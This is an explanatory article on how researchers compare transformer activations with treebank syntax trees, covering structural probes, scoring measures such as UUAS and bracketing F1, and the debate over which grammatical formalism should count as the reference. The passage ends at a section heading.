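# Annotated syntax trees versus structure derived from activations in the study of language models

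## Sentence trees, treebanks and model activations

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the words of a text based on other words in it. Its input is a sequence of words, and developers train it only on prediction. Linguists hold that a sentence also has a hierarchical structure, in which words form phrases and phrases form larger phrases. Researchers have studied extensively whether language models come to represent this structure. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on the syntactic abilities of transformers, the dominant type of language model. Many researchers compare the numbers inside a model with sentence trees that linguists drew beforehand. Others compute a tree from those numbers and then examine what it resembles. Understanding the disagreement between them requires some terms from linguistics and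 machine learning.

### Trees and treebanks

Ambiguous sentences show clearly that there is more to a sentence than the order of its words. *Linguistic Structure Induction from Language Models* (Momen, 2024) uses the example "The girl saw the man with the telescope", which can mean that the girl looked through the telescope or that the man was holding it. The words and their order are the same in both readings, but "with the telescope" belongs with "saw" in the first and with "the man" in the second. A syntactic tree makes that grouping explicit.

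A constituency tree groups the words of a sentence into nested phrases. For "She has slept in the garden" it looks like this, if one leaves out phrases of a single word:

```
[S  She
    [VP  has
         [VP  slept
              [PP  in
                   [NP  the garden]]]]]
```

S stands for sentence, VP for verb phrase, PP for prepositional phrase and NP for noun phrase. The innermost phrase is "the garden". It joins with "in" to form "in the garden", which joins with "slept", and so on until the whole sentence is one phrase. The tree has five phrases of more than one word.

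A dependency tree has no phrase nodes. It links each word to the word it depends on, its head, and one word, the root, depends on no other:

```
slept
 ├── She       subject
 ├── has       auxiliary
 └── garden    oblique modifier
      ├── in   case marker
      └── the  determiner
```

The five links are slept–She, slept–has, slept–garden, garden–in and garden–the. They follow the conventions of Universal Dependencies (UD), an open project in which over 600 contributors annotate many languages consistently. Under UD's *Syntax* guidelines, links hold mainly between content words, and function words such as "has", "in" and "the" attach to the content word most closely related to them, so the root is "slept" rather than "has". This rule is meant to make languages easier to compare. *Universal Dependencies* (de Marneffe, Manning and colleagues, 2021) compares the English phrase "from the room"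 with the Finnish *huoneesta*, in which a word ending expresses "from". If the noun is the head in both languages, the two sentences have the same main links.

The two trees in the example carry different information. A dependency tree also implies groups of words, since each word forms a group with everything that depends on it, directly or through other words. But the UD tree above yields only two groups of more than one word: the whole sentence and "in the garden". It has no group for "the garden", because "in" and "the" both depend on "garden", and none for "slept in the garden" or "has slept in the garden". De Marneffe and colleagues accept this, describing a UD tree as a representation of the observable relations between a predicate and its participants and modifiers, which need not capture the phrases inside a sentence accurately.

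Annotation is the work of assigning such trees to real text, and a treebank is a corpus annotated this way. Momen notes that a team may need months or years to do this work. A parser is a program that assigns a tree to a sentence automatically. Developers usually train it on a treebank, so it applies the treebank's conventions to new text, with some errors.

The Penn Treebank, which Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz (1993) introduced in *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English*, is the standard resource for English constituency trees. According to the abstract, it contains over 4.5 million words of American English. Between 1989 and 1992, the project labelled the words with their parts of speech and annotated over half of the corpus with what the abstract calls skeletal syntactic structure. Universal Dependencies (UD) is the corresponding resource for dependency trees. It grew from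 10 treebanks in 10 languages at its first release, in January 2015, to 339 treebanks in 186 languages in November 2025, according to its *Download UD treebanks* page. The next release, which Zeman (2026) catalogued in *Universal Dependencies 2.18* in May 2026, contains 2,337,062 sentences and about 38.2 million words.

Every treebank follows a formalism, a set of conventions for what counts as the correct tree of a sentence. For the Penn Treebank's second annotation style, these conventions are set out in *Bracketing Guidelines for Treebank II Style* (Bies, Ferguson and colleagues, 1995). Formalisms differ. According to the UD guidelines, many versions of dependency grammar make the function word the head where UD makes it the dependent. When researchers score a model against an annotated tree, they call that tree the reference tree, the "gold tree" or the "ground truth".

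### What a transformer computes

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "She has slept in the garden" would typically give six tokens. A rare word may be split into several, and researchers then have to combine the pieces before making comparisons with a tree over words. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, along with information about the token's position, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, and these vectors are called activations.

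Most of what matters for sentence structure happens in a step called attention. For each token, the layer computes a set of weights, which add up to one, over the tokens available to that token. The layer then forms a weighted sum of vectors computed from those tokens and adds the result to the token's own vector. If the weight from "slept" to "She" is large, the new activation for "slept" will contain much information from "She". A layer runs several of these attention computations in parallel. Each is called an attention head, a term unrelated to the head of a phrase or a dependency link. After attention, the layer transforms each token's vector separately and passes the results to the next layer. The model computes its probabilities for words from the last layer's output.

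Attention makes the vectors depend on the sentence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) explains that older word-vector models assign each word one vector regardless of context. The vector for "garden" is then the same in every sentence, so it cannot record that "garden" depends on "slept" in this one. A transformer's activation for "garden" can record this, but researchers have to test whether it does, because they cannot tell by looking at the numbers. BERT, the 2018 model on which much of this research relies, has 12 layers in its smaller standard version, and each activation has 768 numbers. The six-word example therefore produces 72 vectors containing 55,296 numbers, none of which carries a label such as "subject" or "phrase boundary".

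BERT is a masked, or bidirectional, model. Its developers trained it to predict hidden tokens from the words on both sides, so the activation for "slept" can draw on both "She has" and "in the garden". GPT-2, Llama and the systems behind most current chat assistants are left-to-right, or causal, models, which predict each next word from the words before it. In a causal model, the activation for "slept" is the same whether the sentence continues with "in the garden" or "through the storm", because the layer has no access to later words. Any trace of the link between "slept" and "garden" has to be in the activation for "garden" or a later token.

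This difference limits how far the existing evidence generalizes. In the review by Graichen and colleagues, 59% of the studies examined only bidirectional models, 28% examined only causal ones, and 13% compared the two. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results in their database, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. More recent papers mostly study causal models, but general claims about what "language models" represent still rest largely on one family of older masked models.

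### Scoring one tree against another

For dependency trees the usual measure is the undirected unlabelled attachment score, or UUAS. It is the share of the reference links that a method recovers, ignoring which word is the head and what the relation is called. Suppose a method simply links each word to its neighbour:

She–has, has–slept, slept–in, in–the, the–garden

Two of these links, has–slept and the–garden, are among the five in the UD tree, so the UUAS is 2/5, or 40%. A rule that uses only word order produced this score, so a UUAS means little unless it is compared with the score of such a rule on the same sentences.

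Bracketing F1 compares constituency trees by their phrases. Suppose a method proposes this tree:

[She [has slept] [in [the garden]]]

Excluding single words, the proposed tree contains four phrases: the whole sentence, "has slept", "in the garden" and "the garden". All but "has slept" also occur in the reference tree, which has five. Precision is the share of proposed phrases that are in the reference, here 3/4. Recall is the share of reference phrases that the method proposed, here 3/5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67. Many evaluations leave out the phrase that covers the whole sentence, since every tree has it. Precision then falls to 2/3, recall to 2/4 and F1 to about 0.57. Two published F1 scores are comparable only if they were calculated with the same conventions, such as whether to count the whole sentence as a phrase.

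The example also shows how well a method can score without any knowledge of grammar. In the reference tree for "She has slept in the garden", every word joins with everything to its right. A program that builds this shape for every sentence, without looking at the words, would get an F1 of 100% here. Researchers call this program the right-branching baseline. English branches to the right so often that the baseline also scores competitively on real text, so anyone who claims to have found phrases in a model needs a method that beats it.

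### Where the structure comes from, and whether it changes

Arguments about sentence structure in language models tend to conflate where the structure comes from with whether it changes. Linguists produce annotated structures by applying a formalism, while model-derived structures are computed from a model's activations or outputs without any training on annotated trees. A static structure is a single structure per sentence that stays the same across all models, layers and moments of processing. A dynamic structure may differ between models or layers, and it may change with the words read so far, the context or the stage of training.

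The running example shows why change might matter. After "She has", a reader or a left-to-right model may be at the start of "She has a garden", where "She" depends on the main verb "has". If the next word is "slept", UD attaches "She" to "slept" instead. The treebank's tree describes only the finished sentence, so it doesn't record that "She" could earlier have depended on "has".

Most work with annotated trees treats the structure as fixed. Researchers usually train a probe, a small model that predicts an annotated property from activations. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026), for example, reports UUAS for every layer of versions of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, two left-to-right models, on 3,000 trees from the Penn Treebank. Each sentence has the same reference tree for both models and at all layers.

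Researchers can still use annotated trees to study change. *Derivational Probing* (2025) tracks how UUAS improves from layer to layer to learn whether a sentence's overall structure becomes recoverable before, after or at the same time as its smaller parts. Matsuda and Asahara (2026), in *Probing the Dynamics of Syntactic Ability Acquisition Throughout LLM Pretraining*, follow OLMo-2 through 24 stages of its training, on 33 languages from UD. In both studies, the reference tree stays fixed while the amount of it that researchers can recover from the model changes.

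Model-derived structure can also be static in some respects. In *Perturbed Masking*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) computed trees from BERT without training a probe, by measuring how much one word affects the model's representation of another. This is an early example of parameter-free probing. The method is appealing, as the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) explains, because a probe's own parameters may learn the task from the training data and so misstate what the model represents. The trees that Wu and colleagues extracted could well differ from those of another model, but each describes a finished sentence, as a treebank's tree does. An objection to fixed trees would therefore apply to these trees as well as to those drawn by linguists.

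Deriving a structure from a model without annotated trees also leaves open how to judge it. Momen observes that researchers who induce structures from language models typically still compare them with expert annotation, and that the scores are often too weak to show that the models follow the linguistic framework in question.

Researchers still disagree over how much authority the annotated tree should have. Those who use it have a standard that exists independently of any model and lets them compare one model or layer with another. Critics object that this presupposes the answer, because a model that organised sentences systematically but differently could get the same low score as a model with no structure at all. They would rather build the structure from the activations without deciding its form in advance. Defenders of the annotated tree can reply that a tree-building procedure returns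 a tree for any input, including random numbers, so a derived tree needs some outside support before anyone attributes it to the model. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, used probes of the kind trained on UD trees to measure the distance between a subject and its verb in embedded clauses. In all 13 models they tested, the measured distance was shorter than the baseline in finite clauses and longer in infinitival ones, although the UD distance was the same in every condition. They conclude that the models encode distinctions that UD trees lack. This supports the critics' complaint about the reference tree, but the structure Chen and Chin propose instead comes from another school of linguistics.

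## How a probe scores activations against annotated trees

Much of the work that compares activations with dependency trees uses the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning (2019) introduced in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. They treat a tree as a set of distances, where the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In the UD tree for "She has slept in the garden", "slept" and "garden" are one link apart, while "She" and "the" are three links apart, by way of "slept" and "garden". Joining every pair of words at distance one rebuilds the tree, except for the directions of its links. Activations are vectors, which also have distances between them, so one can test whether those distances match the ones in the tree.

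### From activations to a tree

Activations carry a great deal besides syntax, so the probe doesn't use the raw distances. It first multiplies each activation by a matrix B, a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another, usually shorter one. B keeps or stretches some directions in the activations and shrinks or discards others. If h_i and h_j are the activations for words i and j, the probe's squared distance between the words is

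```
d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))
```

To compute the squared distance between two words, the probe subtracts one activation from the other, multiplies the difference by B, and adds up the squares of the resulting numbers. Suppose activations had only three numbers, the difference between the activations for "has" and "slept" was (0.8, −0.4, 3.0), and B dropped the third number. The squared distance would be 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, and the large difference in the third number would have no effect.

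Squared distance suits trees. If each of the five links in the example has a length of one and its own direction, at right angles to the others, then by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between any two words is exactly the number of links between them. Hewitt and Manning report that squared distances worked better in practice, but leave the reason open.

B comes from training on a treebank, and this is where the annotated tree first affects the result. The language model itself stays fixed. For every pair of words in every training sentence, the procedure compares the probe's squared distance with the distance d_T in the annotated tree, and adjusts B to make the total difference as small as possible:

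```
minimise over B:   Σ_ℓ  (1/|s_ℓ|²)  Σ_i,j  | d_T(w_i, w_j) − d_B(h_i, h_j)² |
```

Here ℓ runs over the sentences and |s_ℓ| is the number of words in sentence ℓ. Dividing by |s_ℓ|² stops long sentences, which have many more word pairs, from dominating. The same B has to serve for all sentences, so the probe tests the quite strict hypothesis that one fixed transformation of the model's activations yields the tree distance between every pair of words in a sentence, including pairs that are not directly linked.

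The table below gives the distances for the running example. In each cell, the left number is the distance in the UD tree, and the right number is an invented squared distance of the kind a trained probe might produce.

| | has | slept | in | the | garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **She** | 2 / 1.7 | 1 / 1.2 | 3 / 2.9 | 3 / 3.3 | 2 / 2.4 |
| **has** | | 1 / 0.8 | 3 / 2.6 | 3 / 3.1 | 2 / 2.2 |
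| **slept** | | | 2 / 1.3 | 2 / 2.1 | 1 / 1.6 |
| **in** | | | | 2 / 1.8 | 1 / 1.1 |
| **the** | | | | | 1 / 0.7 |

The pair She–has contributes |2 − 1.7| = 0.3 to the loss, She–slept contributes 0.2, and slept–in contributes 0.7, the largest term. All 15 pairs add up to 4.2. The formula counts each pair in both orders and divides by 6², so the loss for this sentence is 8.4/36, or about 0.23.

To get a tree from these distances, the researchers compute a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to go through the pairs from the shortest distance upwards and accept each link unless it would close a loop. That gives the–garden (0.7), has–slept (0.8), in–garden (1.1), She–slept (1.2) and slept–in (1.3), which together connect all six words. Four of the five links are in the UD tree. The exception is slept–in, which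 was chosen over slept–garden because 1.3 is smaller than 1.6. The UUAS is 4/5, or 80%, compared with 40% for linking each word to the next.

The tree depends only on the order of the distances. The error of 0.4 for She–garden did not affect the tree, but the errors for slept–in and slept–garden reversed the order of two competing links.

The links in a spanning tree have no direction, so Hewitt and Manning trained another probe to predict depth, the number of links between a word and the root. "Slept" has depth 0, "She", "has" and "garden" have depth 1, and "in" and "the" have depth 2. The depth probe has its own matrix B and predicts a word's depth as the squared length of the transformed activation, ‖Bh_i‖². The word with the smallest value is the predicted root, and in any link the deeper word should be the dependent.

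The two probes can disagree. Suppose the depth probe gives 0.2 for "slept", 1.2 for "garden" and 1.7 for "in" (again invented numbers). In the spanning tree above, "in" is linked to both "slept" and "garden". Because "in" is deeper than either, it would depend on both, which a dependency tree does not allow, and "garden" would depend on nothing. Hewitt and Manning scored distances and depths separately, so their results do not include a score for complete directed trees.

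### The original results

Hewitt and Manning tested BERT and ELMo, a 2018 model that reads text with recurrent networks rather than a transformer. Their reference trees were Penn Treebank parses converted to Stanford Dependencies, a forerunner of UD. They compared the models with four baselines that had some information useful for parsing but should not have been able to parse. The linear baseline joins each word to the next. ELMo0 uses ELMo's vectors for single words, before the model adds any context. Decay0 replaces each of these vectors with a weighted average of all the vectors in the sentence, where a word's weight halves with each step of distance. Proj0 passes the ELMo0 vectors through a recurrent layer with random, untrained weights.

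| Representation | UUAS (%) | Correlation with tree distances | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear baseline | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo0 | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| Decay0 | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Proj0 | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

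Proj0 is the most informative comparison because its layer is the same size as ELMo's but has learned nothing from text. ELMo's 17-point lead over it therefore comes from training on language. The trees from Proj0 were mostly chains of neighbouring words with simple departures. Proj0 scored 59.8% UUAS, so a probe can reach that score with random mixing of nearby words.

Hewitt and Manning varied the number of dimensions that B keeps and found no further gain above 64 or 128, although BERT-large's activations have 1,024. Even a B that reduces BERT-base's 768 dimensions to 64 contains 49,152 learned values, all fitted to annotated trees.

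The choice of layer also depends on the annotated tree. Hewitt and Manning trained a separate probe for each layer, and the layer whose distances agree most closely with the treebank counts as best. In BERT-large this is layer 15 by UUAS and layer 16 by correlation. Chen and Chin call it opportunistic to report only a model's peak layer. When they compared question words with embedded subjects, the effects of finite and infinitival clauses peaked at different layers in all 13 of their models. They therefore report the share of layers at which an effect appears.

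The score counts agreement with annotated trees on unseen sentences that follow the same formalism. Hewitt and Manning knew that some of the formalism's conventions are arbitrary. They argue that distances allow a model to differ from the annotation on, say, the head of a prepositional phrase while still encoding roughly the same overall structure. However, any such difference raises the training loss and lowers the UUAS. In the worked example, slept–in counts as an error under UD, but the same five links would score 100% under Stanford Dependencies, where the preposition connects the verb to the noun.

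Stanford NLP's accompanying post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, states the method's assumption that every sentence has a latent parse tree to which the network has no access. It also acknowledges that a probe tests whether a model encodes syntax in a form this kind of probe can extract, which is a narrower question than whether the model has learned syntax.

### Directions, labels and phrases

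*Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) extended the method to complete dependency trees. Its probe, DepProbe, combines a linear map for distances with another that predicts each word's relation to its head, such as subject or determiner. One of these relations is "root". Once a probe has identified the root, it can direct every link away from that word, so no word can have two heads, unlike in the example above.

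Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also used DepProbe to choose training data for parsers. A developer who wants a parser for one language may have to train it on a treebank of another, and across 13 languages DepProbe identified the best source treebank 94% of the time. The probe is useful for this even if the model organises sentences differently from the treebank, because the parser has to produce treebank trees anyway.

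In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024), Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues use a single matrix to predict links, their labels and their directions. Their polar probe keeps the structural probe's loss for distances and adds a loss for angles. For each link, it computes the transformed difference between the two words, B(h_i − h_j), with the sign set by which word is the head. Training pushes the cosine similarity of two such vectors towards 1 if the links have the same label and towards 0 otherwise. All subject links should therefore point the same way, whatever words they connect, and determiner links should lie at right angles to them. Swapping head and dependent reverses the vector, so the angle also shows which word is the head.

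Diego-Simón and colleagues report that the polar probe outperforms the structural probe nearly twofold. The structural probe is not trained on labels or directions, so a comparison that scores them favours the polar probe. The polar probe captures more detail but also relies more on annotation, because linguists supply the set of relation types as well as the links between words.

Constituency trees need a different procedure because phrases, unlike words, have no activations of their own. They also contain more word groups than dependency trees. Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, found that for the Penn Treebank, 97% of the word groups in the dependency trees also occur in the constituency trees, but only 54% of those in the constituency trees occur in the dependency trees.

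Their probe takes the activations of two neighbouring words and predicts the label of the smallest phrase that contains both. In the running example, the correct answers are S for "She has", VP for "has slept", VP for "slept in", PP for "in the" and NP for "the garden". A second classifier predicts how much deeper or shallower each of these phrases is than the one before. Here each is one level deeper than the last, which distinguishes the two VPs and determines how the phrases nest. A third classifier labels phrases of a single word, and a program can rebuild the labelled tree from all three sets of predictions.

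Trees from RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, reached 82.6% on labelled F1, which counts a phrase as correct only if its label is also right. BERT reached 80.4%, and a version of BERT with random weights reached 51.4%. The F1 scores of RoBERTa and XLNet, another transformer, on individual sentences had a correlation of only 0.52, so the two models differed in which sentences they did well on. This is unlikely to be noise from training the probe, since two sets of trees from RoBERTa agreed with each other at an F1 of 96.3%. Arps and colleagues conclude that the models make different syntactic generalisations, a difference that would not show in similar overall scores against one treebank.

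Words that belong together in a tree often belong together in meaning, so a probe might succeed by using meaning alone. To test this, Arps and colleagues replaced up to two thirds of the words with others that occur in the same grammatical context, producing text such as "Tata Helpern s chairman plus Elsevier Ohls". Accuracy at predicting the smallest shared phrase fell from 84.4% on ordinary text to 73.7% when they trained and tested the probe on the most heavily altered text, but was still about 25 points above the random model. Some of the drop may have come from broken grammar, as the example suggests.

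*Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) tightened the rules for replacing words and ran DepProbe on nonsense sentences in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian. DepProbe kept most of its performance. The drop was larger for left-to-right models than for masked ones, and larger for links than for labels. Raters still judged only 73% of the German and 78% of the English nonsense sentences grammatical, so part of the drop may come from bad grammar rather than lost meaning.

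### Which sentences and links score badly

A single UUAS for a corpus does not show where a probe fails. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues examined the performance of the structural and polar probes link by link. They tested the probes on BERT-large and two left-to-right models from 2023, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, after training them on a UD treebank of English web text. They took all activations from layer 16 because their earlier work had found that it encodes dependency trees best, so the choice of layer again depended on agreement with annotation.

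On ordinary text, accuracy fell as two linked words stood further apart and as the head lay deeper in the tree. At depth 10, the probes did about as well as raw distances between activations, without any B. Accuracy depended little on how predictable the words were, as measured by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a word. Diego-Simón and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes respond more to structure than to word statistics. However, distance in words is a surface property, and it strongly affected accuracy.

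Distance, depth and intervening nouns tend to go together in real text. Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore generated 80,000 sentences in which they could vary them, and checked whether the probes found the link between a subject and its verb:

- **Adverbs between subject and verb**, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A distance of three words was enough to lower accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, though no other noun stood in between. The polar probe declined more slowly than the structural probe.
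- **Prepositional phrases**, as in "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves". The probes often linked the verb to the noun next to it. With a single phrase, the polar probe tended to link the verb to both nouns. A spanning tree has a fixed number of links, so the extra one displaced the link between the preposition and its noun.
- **Clauses inside clauses**, as in "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves". Within such a sentence, accuracy was higher for the inner clauses than for the outer ones. The inner clauses are deeper in the tree, but their subjects and verbs are closer together.
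- **Clauses in a row**, as in "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves". Here the distance between subject and verb stays the same. The probes did best on the first and last clauses and worst in the middle.

In the sentences with prepositional phrases, errors were more common when the intervening noun had the same number as the subject ("the mouse by the cat") than when it differed ("the mouse by the cats"). They were also more common when the verb form was ungrammatical. People tend to get confused in similar ways, but the authors consider the resemblance superficial because the probes also fail on sentences that people find easy.

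These results qualify the impression left by the Stanford NLP post, which showed four sentences in which a probe on BERT-large kept subject and verb close despite several intervening nouns. The post offered them as an illustration and left a full study to others. In the 2025 study, BERT-large was somewhat less prone to this error than the left-to-right models, likely in part because it is bidirectional.

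Scores also vary with the type of link. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored each of 42 relations in the Penn Treebank separately, using BERT-base and four other models. Fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries scored near the top. Links between clauses, such as the one from "burned" to "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven", scored lowest. Adverbial clauses like the one in this example are about as common in the corpus as passive auxiliaries, so frequency does not explain the difference.

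Three quantities together account for about 74% of the variation in score between relations in BERT-base: the average distance between the two words (on a logarithmic scale), the spread of that distance, and the diversity of the heads. Vigneaux and colleagues measured diversity with a version of entropy that counts similar words as partly the same. A relation scores lower if its heads are many and unlike one another. They read this as a limit on how abstractly the models represent syntax, because a fully abstract subject relation would not depend on which verbs head it. The evidence is a correlation across relations in one English corpus, with one probe per layer, and Vigneaux and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown that the models use the encoding the probes detect.

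It is still unclear why the probes make errors on long links. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned to favour neighbouring words, since most links in their training data join adjacent words. The models may also encode trees in a curved form that no linear map can recover, or may not encode them faithfully at all. Critics of annotated trees would add that the models may organise long sentences differently from the treebank.

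## What makes a tree the correct one

A treebank's tree is correct if it follows the treebank's guidelines. Linguists in the tradition of generative grammar, which Noam Chomsky founded in the 1950s, apply a different standard, though neither was designed for language models. To these linguists, a grammar is a theory of what speakers know about their language. It consists of rules or operations that define which strings of words are sentences and assign each sentence a structural description for each of its readings, so "The girl saw the man with the telescope" has two.

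### Structure as a theory of speakers' knowledge

Speakers cannot report the structure of their sentences. As Johnsen (2025) explains in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, linguists infer it from patterns in what speakers accept and reject. In a standard example, English speakers turn "The boy who is crying will go outside" into the yes/no question "Will the boy who is crying go outside?" A rule that moved the first auxiliary to the front would produce "Is the boy who crying will go outside?", which they reject. Speakers move the main clause's auxiliary, and a rule can only find it by treating "the boy who is crying" as a unit. Linguists include that unit in the structural description because it explains the judgments. On this view, a description is correct if it belongs to the grammar that best explains what speakers accept.

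Generative linguists call this knowledge competence and distinguish it from the way people process sentences in real time. A grammar "generates" a sentence the way an equation generates a curve, which implies nothing about the order of steps in speaking or listening. Generative linguists can still make strong claims about the mind. *Large language models are not about natural language* (Bolhuis et al., 2025) describes human language as a computational system inside the mind that recursively generates hierarchical thought structures. The paper argues that language models are useless for linguistics because they are probabilistic and learn from strings of words.

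Johnsen collected the same kind of evidence from language models by asking GPT-4 and Llama 3 to rate 80 sets of English and Norwegian sentences from 1 to 5. GPT-4's ratings matched the expected judgments on all the English yes/no questions. But Johnsen's ungrammatical example, "Had the boy who is crying will go outside?", has an extra auxiliary, so a model could reject it without identifying where the main clause begins. On questions such as "Which book did John read and Mary review?", where one question word fills a gap in both halves, GPT-4 matched 83% of the English judgments and 29% of the Norwegian ones. Johnsen warns against concluding from such ratings that the structure exists inside the model.

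### How treebank trees differ from generative descriptions

Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, traces dependency trees to a separate theory that the French linguist Lucien Tesnière published in 1959, so UD trees are not simplified versions of these structural descriptions. Kennedy considers the Penn Treebank's annotation relatively atheoretical, although its phrases look closer to generative grammar. The annotation allows a phrase to have any number of parts, for instance, while generative analyses in Kennedy's account allow only two.

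In current generative theories, an operation called Merge builds the structure. It joins two items into a larger one, or takes a part of the existing structure and joins a copy of it at the top. Speakers usually pronounce only one of the copies. If we apply Kennedy's analysis of "The moose ate my pumpkin" to the running example, leaving out several nodes, we get:

```
1  [the garden]
2  [in [the garden]]
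3  [slept [in [the garden]]]
4  [She [slept [in [the garden]]]]
5  [has [She [slept [in [the garden]]]]]
6  [She [has [(She) [slept [in [the garden]]]]]]
```

The silent copy in parentheses shows that "She" both names the one who slept and determines the form "has" rather than "have". A dependency tree gives each word a single head, so it can show only one of these connections as a link. Other silent elements have no pronounced copy. In Kennedy's tree for the moose sentence, for example, the past tense has its own node, although no separate word expresses it.

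A finished description like line 6 is static, but the theory also includes a derivation, whose steps can matter. In the phase theory that Chen and Chin draw on, later operations can't reach the inside of certain units, called phases, once the derivation has completed them. In "What did she think he ate?", the word "what" starts as the object of "ate" and has to stop at the edge of each phase on its way to the front. These steps still don't follow the order of speech. The first step in the example above joins "the" and "garden", the last two words that a listener hears.

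Data for probes usually leave out movement and silent elements. A structural probe compares the activations of words, and a silent copy has no token, so it has no activation. Kennedy adds that annotating trees with movement and silent elements would be expensive, and that generative linguists disagree about the analysis of many sentences, so they could challenge any reference tree.

### Trees that grow word by word, and structure from usage

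Dynamic Syntax is a grammar formalism in which word order matters. Eshghi and Ashrafzadeh (2023) describe it in *Learning to generate and corr- uh I mean repair language in real-time* as having no separate level of structure over words. Its trees represent meaning, and its syntax consists of constraints on how a tree may grow as each word arrives.

The process for "John arrives" starts with a single node that carries a requirement to become a complete proposition. General rules add a node below it for a participant and another for a predicate, each with its own requirement. "John" satisfies the first, and a pointer moves to the predicate node. "Arrives" satisfies the second, the two meanings combine, and no requirement remains. A string of words is grammatical in a given context if some sequence of steps ends in a complete tree with no requirements left. After "John" alone, the tree is incomplete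 but well formed, and the formalism describes it as fully as the final tree.

This also covers speech that treebank guidelines handle awkwardly. When a speaker says "the bell r- the doorbell rang", the Dynamic Syntax model backtracks to an earlier partial tree and continues from there, keeping a record of the abandoned words because later speech may refer to them. UUAS can't score this structure because its nodes stand for meanings, so it has no links between words to count. However, linguists still specify the Dynamic Syntax grammar or learn it from data before they look at any language model. Using it as the reference would therefore give a researcher a dynamic structure that was not derived from the model.

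*Not-So-Strange Love* (McCoy, 2026) describes a dispute between generative and usage-based linguists over what guides language learning. Generative linguists argue that innate predispositions for certain formal properties guide it. Usage-based linguists argue that the statistics of language use do, and that formal structure emerges from these statistics. On the usage-based view, structure can therefore be a matter of degree.

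Construction grammar, which many usage-based linguists favour, treats patterns as pairings of form and meaning. "She baked him a cake" implies that he was to receive the cake, though "bake" on its own does not. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (Li, 2022) tested for such patterns by putting verbs into sentences of random words and measuring whether the verb's activation was closer to that of a typical verb of the construction, such as "gave", than to those of typical verbs of other constructions. The experiment required no tree, and Li concludes from it that the models contain knowledge of constructions.

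### The critique, premise by premise

The objection to annotated trees runs roughly as follows:

- Premise 1: A probe's score measures agreement with a reference tree.
- Premise 2: A formalism that researchers chose beforehand determines that tree.
- Premise 3: Formalisms differ on what the correct tree is.
- Conclusion 1: A low score cannot distinguish a model with no sentence structure from a model with another structure.
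- Conclusion 2: A high score cannot show that the model uses the chosen formalism.

That a score measures agreement is true by definition, but it doesn't follow that a probe can find a treebank's trees in anything.

The formalism only partly determines the tree. UD's guidelines determine whether "has" or "slept" is the root, and a different committee could have decided otherwise. But the annotator has to decide from the meaning whether the girl or the man had the telescope, and nearly any formalism would have to represent that decision somehow. A reference tree thus mixes conventions with facts about the sentence, and the critique is strongest where a score depends on the conventions.

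The differences between formalisms can be large. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) is an alternative to UD that makes function words the heads. Under SUD, the running example has these links:

has–She, has–slept, slept–in, in–garden, garden–the

Three of them, has–slept, in–garden and garden–the, also occur in the UD tree. A perfect SUD tree therefore has a UUAS of 3/5, or 60%, against UD. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is stricter because it also counts the direction of each link. It is the share of words that have the right head. The SUD tree has a UAS of 1/6, since only "the" has the same head in both trees. The table also includes two trees from earlier examples, the one that links each word to the next and the one derived from the invented probe distances.

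| Tree | UUAS against UD | UUAS against SUD |
|---|---|---|
| UD tree | 5/5 | 3/5 |
| SUD tree | 3/5 | 5/5 |
| Each word linked to the next | 2/5 | 4/5 |
| Tree from the invented probe distances | 4/5 | 4/5 |

A rule that uses no grammatical information agrees better with SUD here than the correct UD tree does. One sentence is weak evidence about averages, but it shows that the choice of formalism also changes how strong the baseline is. The tree from the probe distances has one error under either formalism, slept–in under UD and She–slept under SUD. Neither error is necessarily a mistake about the sentence. "She" is connected to both "has" and "slept", and in the generative analysis it occupies a position next to each.

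These scores are for finished trees, and a probe's training can remove part of the difference. Suppose a model's activations encoded SUD trees perfectly, with each type of link along its own direction. In "She has slept", "She" and "has" are two links apart in UD but only one in SUD, so a probe trained on UD would have to stretch the subject link. In "She slept", the two formalisms agree, so the probe would have to keep the subject link at length one. No single matrix can do both. The probe's distances would therefore contain errors even though the model encoded SUD syntax perfectly, as Conclusion 1 describes.

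### Probing the same models under different formalisms

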